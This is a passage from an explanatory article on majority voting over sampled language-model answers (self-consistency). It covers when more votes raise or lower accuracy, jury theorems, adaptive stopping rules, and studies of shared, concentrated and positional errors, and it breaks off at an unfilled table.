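2. The correct answer had k + 1 votes, the smallest possible majority, and both new samples are wrong. The vote changes from right to wrong.

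Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives the change in accuracy:

P(2k + 3) − P(2k + 1) = C(2k + 1, k + 1) · [q(1 − q)]^(k+1) · (2q − 1).

Because of the last factor, two more votes help if q is above one half and hurt if it is below. The power of q(1 − q) determines how quickly these changes shrink, and they shrink most slowly when q is close to one half. We can leave out even numbers of votes because, with random tie-breaking, 2k votes are exactly as accurate as 2k − 1.

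Suppose that 60% of the questions have a success rate of 0.8 and the other 40% have a success rate of 0.3. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy on the easier questions by 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.096 and lowers it on the harder ones by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084. The overall change is 0.6 × 0.096 − 0.4 × 0.084 = 0.024, so accuracy rises from 0.600 to 0.624.

| Votes | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
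|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.00% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.40% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.05% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.04% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 62.78% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 62.43% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.00% |

As votes are added, accuracy keeps rising on the easier questions and falling on the harder ones, but the gains shrink faster than the losses. This is because q(1 − q) is 0.16 for the easier questions and 0.21 for the harder ones. At the first step the gains are 1.71 times as large as the losses. Each further step multiplies that ratio by 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76, so it falls to 1.31 at the second step and 0.995 at the third. Overall accuracy therefore peaks at five votes and then declines towards 60%, where it started.

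Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise. In one of Liu's examples, it starts at 75%, dips to 73.8% at five votes and eventually climbs to 79.2%. A researcher who stopped at five votes would conclude that voting lowers accuracy. Liu proves that accuracy at any finite set of vote counts can't determine the limit without assumptions about the questions. For example, three or five votes give an accuracy close to 50% whether every question has a success rate of 0.51 or 0.49, but with more votes accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

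How fast accuracy levels off also depends on how many questions have success rates near one half. If no success rate is within 0.2 of one half, as in the example above, 51 votes bring accuracy to within 1.7 percentage points of its limit. If the success rates are spread smoothly through one half, Liu's bound on the remaining distance shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of votes, so halving the bound takes four times as many votes.

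With three or more possible answers, the success rate alone no longer determines how voting affects accuracy. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40%. If a single wrong answer has the remaining 60%, three votes are right 35.2% of the time, and accuracy falls toward zero as votes are added. If two wrong answers have 30% each, three votes are right 42.4% of the time, and accuracy rises toward 100%. Forecasting accuracy on such questions therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which can't be learned from a record that only marks each sample right or wrong.

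Accuracy can rise and then fall with more votes even on a single problem. Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer and a 41% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, and many rare answers share the rest. One sample is right 40% of the time. By the normal approximation, a vote over 100 samples is right about 46% of the time, because the rare answers almost never win but either of the two leading answers still can. With 10,000 samples, the leading wrong answer usually wins, and accuracy drops to about 13%.

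### Precision is a different limit

Repeated samples can also be used to estimate a model's accuracy. That estimate has a separate limit, which is easy to confuse with the limit of voting because many samples add little in both cases.

Suppose a researcher draws problems at random from a large pool and wants to know the model's average single-sample accuracy on the pool. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, simply because some problems are easier than others. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this tendency. If s is the average success rate, ρ is the variance of the problems' success rates divided by s(1 − s). Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household. Their formula for the effective sample size of n attempts at one problem is

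n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at 0.47 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. For the purpose of estimating average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at one problem are then worth about as much as single attempts at two different problems.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a success rate of about 0.27 on MATH-500, and ρ was about 0.40. With these values, one sample for each of the 500 problems gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Taking 256 samples per problem lowers it only to 1.3 points, and more samples would barely reduce it further. One sample for each of 1,000 problems would give 1.4 points, almost the same precision with less than one hundredth of the samples.

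None of this determines which answer a vote selects. Imagine two benchmarks on which every problem has a success rate of exactly 40%. Difficulty doesn't vary, so ρ is zero on both, and extra samples keep making the estimate of average accuracy more precise. As samples are added, voting approaches 100% accuracy on the first benchmark, where the most common wrong answer to every problem has a probability of 25%, and zero on the second, where it has a probability of 50%.

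Bay and Yearick also checked whether the 256 samples for a given MATH-500 problem depended on one another. Across five separate sessions, a problem's success rate barely changed beyond ordinary sampling noise, and the corresponding correlation was about 0.0007. Dependence between samples therefore doesn't explain why the vote's accuracy leveled off at 45%. It leveled off because the most common answer was wrong on the other problems.

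Adding problems makes a benchmark score more precise, but getting better answers requires changing the answer distribution. Bay and Yearick recommend spreading the answers out, for instance with a higher temperature or more varied prompts, but they present the effect on voting as an untested prediction. The experiments with varied prompts described earlier are a reason for doubt, because they raised coverage without consistently helping the vote.

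### Stopping once the winner is clear

On most problems, the leading answer settles after a few samples, so drawing the same number for every problem is wasteful. A stopping rule ends sampling once the leading answer seems unlikely to change, given the votes so far.

Adaptive consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, estimates the probability that the model is more likely to produce the leading answer than the runner-up. It counts only the votes for these two answers and models the leader's unknown share with a beta distribution. Starting from a uniform prior, a lead of three votes to none gives a probability of 94%, and five to none gives 98%. The ten samples in the running example, with four votes for 48 and three for 36, give only 64%, so sampling would continue.

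Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, use a simpler rule, drawing samples in small groups and stopping once all the samples in a group agree. With groups of eight and a maximum of 64 samples, GPT-4 used 42.4 samples per problem on MATH and kept its accuracy of 60.3%. On GSM8K, with groups of five and a maximum of 40, it used only eight samples per problem. The savings depend on how often the model's samples agree. Llama-2-7B, which solved fewer than 8% of the MATH problems, still used 62.5 of its 64 samples.

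Li and colleagues calculate that the risk of stopping on an answer other than the mode is at most 0.2%, but they use a normal approximation that is too optimistic for a group of eight samples. An answer that is not the mode can have a probability of almost one half, and all eight samples in a group then agree on it with a probability of nearly 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Sampling up to eight groups gives such an answer several chances to be unanimous in a group. The risk is still small for most problems, since few have two answers with probabilities that close to one half.

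*Best-of-∞* accounts for the possibility that the model has likely answers that haven't appeared yet, a complication the other two rules largely avoid. Its prior reserves some probability for these unseen answers. After each sample, it computes a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes support the claim that the current leader is the mode. Sampling ends when the factor passes a chosen threshold or the budget runs out. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on MATH-500, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. Token savings were smaller because the problems where sampling stops early tend to be easy ones with short responses.

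All three rules are ways of finding the mode, the answer the model gives most often. *Best-of-∞* proves that its method returns the mode with certainty as the budget and the threshold grow, provided that the mode is unique and the number of possible answers is finite. The proof doesn't show that the mode is correct. On problem C in the five-problem benchmark, a stopping rule that reliably finds the mode returns the wrong answer almost every time, whereas a single sample is right 25% of the time. When a stopping rule reports 95% confidence, the figure refers to having found the mode, and a user who reads it as the chance of a correct answer will be misled.

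### Gains on current models

Recently measured gains range from zero to several percentage points. One of the larger gains comes from a 2026 commonsense reasoning competition, in which each question has four options and a system must select all the correct options and no others. *Route-Verify-Vote* (Xiao, 2026) describes an entry that used a pruned version of Qwen 3.5 with 28 billion parameters and voted over complete sets of options.

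| Samples per question | Accuracy on 1,000 test questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% |
| 16 | 74.6% |
| 32 | 75.9% |
| 64 | 76.6% |
| 128 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 77.2% |
| 512 | 77.3% |

The first 32 samples added 5.2 points and the next 480 added 1.4. From 32 samples on, each doubling of the number of samples added about half as much as the one before. Xiao used feedback from the official test scores to improve the prompts, so the absolute scores are probably higher than they would be on new questions. This affects the comparison between numbers of votes less, because the prompts stayed the same.

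Xiao's data also show that the gains come mostly from questions with close votes. In a vote over 16 samples, 457 of the 1,000 questions were unanimous. Xiao drew 16 more samples for the 201 questions on which the leader was ahead by six votes or fewer. The winning answer changed on only 33 of them, and in 29 of those the original lead had been two votes or fewer. A stopping rule that continued until the lead reached 12 votes matched the 77.3% of the 512-sample vote with an average of 63 samples per question. Xiao acknowledges that a fixed threshold is crude. When two answers compete closely, the lead varies by about 6 votes after 32 samples and by about 23 after 512, so a lead of 12 is convincing early on but means little at the end.

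Voting achieved almost nothing in a study of legal documents. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. They sent the same request twelve times for each of 30 contracts and calculated the average result of a vote among three of the twelve responses.

| Model | One response | Vote among three |
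|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 82.5% | 82.9% |

The uncertainty interval for every change includes zero, and each vote cost three times as much as a single response. On another 93 contracts, with three differently arranged requests instead of identical ones, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.4, and every interval again included zero. There were too few contracts to rule out a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely because the models often repeated the same answer. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer all twelve times for each of the 30 contracts, so voting could not change its results. On the 93 additional contracts, between 42% and 74% of each model's errors came from cases where all twelve responses gave the same wrong label.

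Three votes also cannot raise accuracy by much. Zhang and colleagues count a three-way split as wrong, so the vote is right only if at least two responses are correct. If responses are independent and each is correct with probability q, the gain on a question is q(1 − q)(2q − 1), the first step of Liu's identity. This gain is at most 0.096, when q is about 0.79, so three votes would add fewer than ten percentage points even if every question had that success rate. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing.

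In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used models to judge, yes or no, whether a research report or a record of an AI system's programming work met a specific requirement. Voting among repeated judgments by the same model helped, especially on the programming records, where single judgments were less reliable. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and further votes changed the results little. Peng and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes that a judge makes consistently.

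Such results are hard to compare because the room for improvement differs. A model that is right 93% of the time can gain at most seven points. The share of errors that voting removes accounts for this difference. The table below adds the three Llama models from 2024 discussed above.

| Model and task | Votes | One sample | Vote | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | Up to 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 4 | 57% |
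| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | Up to 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 10 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 18 | 25% |
| Pruned Qwen 3.5, commonsense reasoning | 32 | 70.7% | 75.9% | 5.2 | 18% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5, contracts | 3 | 82.5% | 82.9% | 0.4 | 2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, contracts | 3 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 | 0% |

The three Llama models rank in the opposite order when gains are measured by the share of errors eliminated instead of points gained. The 70B model gained the fewest points but eliminated the largest share of its errors. Neither measure makes the comparison entirely fair, because the tasks and the numbers of votes also differ.

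A model can have a high error rate and still gain nothing from voting. Gemini-3.5-Flash was wrong on about a sixth of the contract questions, but voting could not help because its answers never varied. The most that a large vote can add is the modal hit rate minus the accuracy of a single sample. A few dozen samples on a set of problems with known answers are often enough to estimate both and to judge whether more votes are worth paying for on that kind of problem.

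## When agreement is evidence of correctness

A user without an answer key sees only the votes. To infer from them that the winning answer is right, the user needs some reason to expect the correct answer to be the model's most common one. The best-known argument of this kind comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about when a majority of jurors can be trusted.

### Jury theorems

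Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that the voters judge independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes), and the probability approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. But if each voter is wrong more than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost always wrong.

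*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended Condorcet's jury theorem to plurality votes among more than two options. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one, even with a probability below one half, then the correct option is the most likely to win with any number of voters. Its chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

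The proof of the second result pairs each possible vote count with the count in which the two answers' totals are swapped. In the running example, each sample has a 40% chance of ending on 48 and a 25% chance of ending on 36. A count in which 48 beats 36 by four votes to three is therefore 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 times as likely as its counterpart. For a lead of d votes, the ratio is 1.6 to the power d, so every count in which 36 wins has a more likely counterpart in which 48 wins.

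List and Goodin also calculated how often the correct option wins outright, treating ties as failures.

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the wrong options | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| 40% | 35%, 25% | 41% | 61% | 69% |
| 40% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 51% | 77% | 87% |
| 35% | 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 51% | 88% | 97% |

With 101 voters, the least popular correct option in the table wins most often, because its strongest rival is far behind.

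For samples from a language model, this is the familiar convergence to the mode, plus the assumption that the mode is correct.

### What independence requires

Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) that votes are correlated whenever they have common causes, such as a witness all the jurors heard or a way of thinking they all learned. If one juror reaches the wrong verdict, the witness is more likely to have been misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too.

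The usual repair is to assume independence only after fixing the common causes. Once we know exactly what the witness said, we can learn nothing more about one juror's vote from another's. But the jurors must then be competent under those same conditions, and people who are right in most trials may usually be wrong in trials with a convincing liar. Fixing more common causes makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it harder to believe that jurors are competent in every case.

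Dietrich and Spiekermann resolve this tension with a theorem that lets competence vary from case to case, as long as it tends to be above one half. Majority votes are still more reliable in larger groups, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100% if some cases are misleading. The limit is the probability that a case favors the correct answer, plus half the probability that it favors neither side.

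With a language model, the common causes are easy to hold fixed because every sample comes from the same model, prompt, settings and question. Each sample uses fresh random numbers, so the samples are independent given those causes. A shared influence, such as a misconception from the training data or an ambiguous phrase in the prompt, shapes the answer distribution from which all the samples are drawn. Competence then means that the correct answer is the mode for this particular question, which is true of some questions and false of others. Independence guarantees that a large enough vote finds the mode, but not that the mode is correct.

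Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether real samples behave like independent draws in votes that a wrong answer had won. For each question, they used other batches of samples to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the winner's vote share in the simulated and real votes. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement, both on AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

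The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in existing GPT-4.1 data on GPQA-Diamond, but only 59% to 78% on AIME. Modest variation in the model's preferences between batches would be enough to explain the rest, so the gap does not show that the samples influenced one another. The GPT-4.1 data also came from a different collection process that did not record the temperature, so Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the model from that of the process.

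Adding voters can keep improving a decision if each one brings new evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, though something in the patient's body could interfere with all the tests. Sampling a model again is more like asking another doctor to read the same scan. In mathematics this can be enough, because the question contains everything needed to answer it and another attempt may avoid a slip. More samples do not help when most of them share the same misunderstanding.

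### How far errors scatter

The main reason to expect the most common answer to be correct is Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that mistakes lead to many different answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues also used this hypothesis to explain why voting works.

However, the number of possible wrong answers matters less than how many of the errors land on the most popular one. Let q be the probability of the correct answer and c the fraction of errors that end on the leading wrong answer. The correct answer is the mode if q is greater than c(1 − q), which is the same as

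q > c / (1 + c).

| Situation | Share of errors on the leading wrong answer | Correct answer is the mode if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 100% | 50% |
| Four options, errors evenly spread | 33% | 25% |
| The running example | 42% | 29% |
| 1,000 possible answers, errors evenly spread | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 possible answers, one misconception behind most errors | 90% | 47% |

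With a thousand possible answers, one strong misconception makes the vote almost as demanding as a yes-or-no question.

Errors are most likely to produce different answers in long calculations with a numerical result. Suppose a calculation has 50 steps, and at each step the model has a 5% chance of writing one of five equally likely wrong numbers. If every error leads to a different wrong answer, only 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of samples are correct. But no wrong answer has a probability above about 0.08%, so the correct answer is 95 times as likely as the most likely wrong one. A hundred samples would include about eight correct ones and rarely more than two with the same wrong answer. A vote would therefore usually be right even though more than 90% of samples are wrong.

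A single mistake can undo this if the model makes it more often than it takes the correct step. Suppose that at one of the 50 steps the model makes the same mistake 60% of the time and takes the correct step 35% of the time. The final answer that follows from the mistake is then 1.7 times as likely as the correct one, no matter how reliable the other 49 steps are. Counting three days instead of four in the bakery problem is this kind of mistake.

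A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong answers, so unrelated mistakes often fall on the same one. Test writers may also choose wrong options that match common misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that one plausible wrong option can attract most of the wrong votes. When they simulated the GPT-4.1 votes with errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, the simulated votes showed only 34% to 55% as much agreement as the real ones. Real errors were therefore far more concentrated, though this comparison covers only votes that ended on a wrong answer.

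The effect of answer format is less clear. Voting raised the accuracy of the largest Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, where answers are open-ended, and from 63.9% to 75.0% on a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The multiple-choice gain was smaller in points, but voting reduced errors by 31% there, compared with 25% on MATH. These results show that voting can work well on multiple-choice questions, but they cannot isolate the effect of having fewer options because the subjects and the numbers of votes also differed.

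Reasoning may scatter errors less than the original hypothesis suggests. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that errors become more concentrated when a model reasons before answering, although its evidence that this makes voting less useful is only suggestive.

### What nine votes out of ten are worth

After a vote, the user knows roughly how often the model gives each answer. Goodin and Estlund (2004) show in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that if a large electorate of independent, equally competent voters splits 60 to 40 between two options, each voter's chance of being right was either about 60% or about 40%, and we can't tell which from the vote alone. In the running example, thousands of samples would show that the model answers 48 about 40% of the time and 36 about 25% of the time. Its chance of being right on this question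 is therefore about 40% if 48 is correct and at most about 25% if it isn't, and the user needs other information to decide between the two.

The choice would be easy if we knew that the model was equally reliable on every question. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, study this case for questions with two options. If each response is independently right with probability p, and the winner leads by d votes, the odds that the winner is correct are

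(p / (1 − p))ᵈ to 1.

With p = 0.7, an 8–6 vote is right 84.5% of the time. So is a 101–99 vote, since only the size of the lead matters. Some disagreement is normal even among reliable voters. With 20 responses that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet 61% of votes have at least two responses on each side.

But no model is equally reliable on every question, and users can't tell from a unanimous vote whether the answer is right. For example, in a hypothetical set of problems, 80% are straightforward, and the model answers each of these correctly with probability 0.9. The other 20% are misleading, and on each of these the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.9 and never gives the correct one. The remaining samples on both kinds of problem are various wrong answers, each of them rare.

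Suppose nine out of ten samples on a problem agree. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the initial odds by the likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how often straightforward and misleading problems produce such a vote:

1. Before the vote, the odds that the problem is straightforward are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1.
2. A straightforward problem produces nine votes for the correct answer with probability 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 38.7%.
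3. A misleading problem produces nine votes for its common wrong answer with exactly the same probability.
4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds remain 4 to 1. The chance that the winning answer is correct is still 80%.

Nine samples are extremely unlikely to agree on a rare answer, so we can ignore that possibility. Ninety votes out of a hundred would also leave the chance at 80%, because the two kinds of problem would again produce that result equally often.

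If the common wrong answer on misleading problems has a probability of only 0.5, it gets nine of ten votes with a probability of 10 × 0.5⁹ × 0.5, or about 1%. The likelihood ratio is then about 40, so the odds that the winning answer is correct rise from 4:1 to about 159:1, a probability of 99.4%.

| Probability of the common wrong answer on misleading problems | Chance the winner is correct after 9 votes out of 10 | After 90 votes out of 100 |
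|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |
| 70% | 92.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 85.2% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The value of agreement depends on how concentrated the model's errors are. Drawing more samples makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones if the samples agree less often when the model is wrong, but not if they agree equally often either way.

Voting is still useful in the last case, because it raises accuracy from 72% for a single sample to 80%. But samples on the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If one is correct, another is correct 90% of the time, but if the first is wrong, the second is correct only 26% of the time. If the samples were independent and each right 72% of the time, a large vote would almost always be right.

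Stronger agreement can even make the winning answer less likely to be correct. If the common wrong answer on misleading problems has a probability of 0.99, a winner with nine votes out of ten has a 94% chance of being correct, but a winner with all ten has only a 61% chance. This is because misleading problems nearly always produce a unanimous vote, while straightforward ones do so only about a third of the time. Goodin and Estlund make a similar point about the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which authorized military action in Vietnam and which only two US senators opposed. They doubt that senators were almost certain to judge such a matter correctly, and think it more plausible that nearly all of them relied on the same false account from President Johnson.

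Nobody knows these probabilities in advance. A developer can estimate how likely an answer with nine votes out of ten is to be correct by checking how often such answers are right on similar problems with known answers. This check is still needed when the votes come from different models, because different models can share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found this for models that judge other models' responses.

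### Repeated readings of one chain of reasoning

Some methods look for agreement within a single response. Models trained to reason may write thousands of tokens before answering, so stopping early can save a lot of computation. One method probes the model at intervals by interrupting its reasoning, adding a phrase such as "Final Answer:", and recording what it answers. If several probes in a row return the same answer, the program stops the reasoning and uses that answer.

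These probes are not separate votes, because each one reads the same chain of reasoning as the one before, plus a little more text, so an early mistake can affect all of them. In an example from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026), a model answered 37 on ten consecutive probes, then continued reasoning and reached the correct answer, 46. A rule that required three matching answers would have stopped after 256 tokens and returned 37. Ten separate samples that all ended on 37 would have been good evidence that 37 was the mode, but these ten probes came from one unfinished sample.

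Mo and colleagues generated 1,500 complete responses to MATH-500 problems with a small reasoning model and probed them afterwards. The first answer that three consecutive probes agreed on, without hedging words such as "wait", was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the completed responses.

Many of the early answers seem to have been guesses that the probe forced the model to make. Mo and colleagues tested this across two models and three mathematics benchmarks by probing the same unfinished text with two wordings. In the first tenth of a response, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Two people also examined 134 cases in which the probes had agreed on a wrong answer, and found that the model had settled on that answer in only about a quarter of them.

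Requiring more probes to agree reduces the problem, but it also removes most of the savings.

| Consecutive probes that must agree | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With the 12-probe rule, 216 stops returned an answer that the model later abandoned. If it had continued, the model would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these cases and lost a correct one in only 16. None of the 3,520 agreement rules that Mo and colleagues tried saved 10% of the tokens without lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not directly vary the dependence between probes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that dependence from the effect of asking for an answer too early.

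## When consensus is only a shared error

The misleading problems above were hypothetical, but real models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time, and other models often give it too.

### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a mistake a self-consistent error. To find these errors, they have a model answer each question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. When the greedy answer is wrong, they call the error self-consistent if all 16 responses mean the same thing and inconsistent if even one differs.

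Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, were tested on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, which vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, or even slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which voting cannot correct, therefore made up a growing share of errors as models got larger. The questions asked for short facts, so the pattern may not hold for long calculations. Some of the self-consistent errors would probably have varied at a higher temperature.

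Methods that use disagreement to detect errors fail when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy, for example, groups sampled responses by meaning and treats a wide spread across groups as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues measured how often a random wrong answer gets a higher semantic entropy than a random correct one, where guessing would score 50%. Across four models and two sets of questions, the method scored 82% to 92% on inconsistent errors but only 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, because answers with the same meaning all fall into one group.

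A small classifier that uses the model's internal activations did better. With Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, it scored 79% on self-consistent errors, and 87% when it also used the activations of a second model processing the same response. But the classifier was trained on answers marked right or wrong, which makes it an external verifier.

A model's sampled answers can be nearly unanimous even when it lacks the information to answer the question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, took nine reading-comprehension questions with three options each, withheld the passages, and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Nine questions are too few to show how common this is.

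### How well vote share predicts correctness

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied less extreme agreement in a much larger set of responses. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. They wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, producing 265,000 responses.

For each combination of model, prompt type and benchmark, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the winning answer's vote share and whether that answer was correct. All twelve correlations were positive, but they ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. They were higher on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond in every case, as one would expect if errors scatter more among AIME's thousand possible answers than among GPQA-Diamond's four.

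The table shows how often at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer to a GPQA-Diamond question, and how often that answer was wrong. Each pair of rows compares results from the same group of people on the same questions.

| Model and prompt | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Wrong winners among those votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain prompt | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 77% | 48% |
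| GPT-4.1-mini, plain prompt | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompt asking for reasoning | 59% | 28% |

GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's, but its votes were no more accurate. They were right 48% of the time, against 52% for the smaller model. Ding had no record of the exact model versions the course used, so he repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average vote share, at 89% against 82%, and both models' votes were right 48% of the time.

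The 48% error rate comes from prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which self-consistency normally relies on. Asking for such reasoning lowered the error rate among GPT-4.1-mini's high-agreement votes from 39% to 28%. Ding also suspects that a minority of the GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make the models look worse than they are.

Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples for each with the options in their original order and in two random orders. If a model strongly favors an option because of its content, that option should win in any order. The same option won in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. For both models, the letter D also received only about 16% of votes instead of the expected 25%. A vote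 of 45 to 5 for option C may therefore partly reflect its position in the list.

Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but with so few questions the drops could be partly due to chance. A general preference for certain letters wouldn't by itself explain the drops, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order.

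Byerly (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, found that voting on long inputs amplified position-related errors instead of adding varied lines of reasoning.

### Why a vote can hurt most questions and still raise the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* counts the questions on which voting makes a correct answer less likely. For each question, it compares the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote among 64. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions at least 64 times each at a temperature of 0.7, writing out their reasoning.

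| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered the chance of a correct answer | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but slightly raised the average, because the gain on one question can be larger than the loss on another. If the most likely answer is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 50%, so voting over many samples can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. If the most likely answer is correct, its probability on a four-option question can be as low as 25%, so voting over many samples can raise accuracy by up to 75 points.

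The headline figures mean that voting was more likely to hurt than help someone with one particular hard question. They don't mean that voting made these models worse overall, because they count a fall from 2% to zero the same as a fall of 47 points.

The result held up on 151 questions set aside to test it. Before analyzing them, the study predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them, and it did so on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen's average accuracy on these questions was 31.8% with or without voting.

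Llama's figure is less informative because the model barely beat random guessing, which would score 25%. If a model arbitrarily favored one option on every four-option question, its favorite would be wrong on about 75% of them, and voting would hurt on those questions.

High agreement didn't reliably identify the questions on which voting was safe. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half did. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so its winning answers were no more accurate when agreement was high. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* leaves the explanation as an open problem.

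Zhang and colleagues showed in simulations that samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. They also found that winning answers with high agreement were right between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

One might expect a model that reasons at length before answering to avoid such traps. Comparing different models can't show whether this is true, because reasoning models also differ from others in their data, size and training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* removes these differences by using Qwen3, an open model whose long reasoning phase can be turned on or off without changing its parameters.

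The comparison uses a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from the samples, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In the running example, six of the ten samples were wrong. Three gave 36 and the other three gave 51, 12 and 40. The index is (3 × 2)/(6 × 5), or 0.2. It would be 1 if all six had given the same answer and 0 if all six had differed. The index for a whole benchmark is the average over every problem with at least two wrong samples.

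Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered each of 1,171 problems eight times in each setting, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, AIME and AMC (both high school mathematics competitions), and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
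|---|---|---|---|---|
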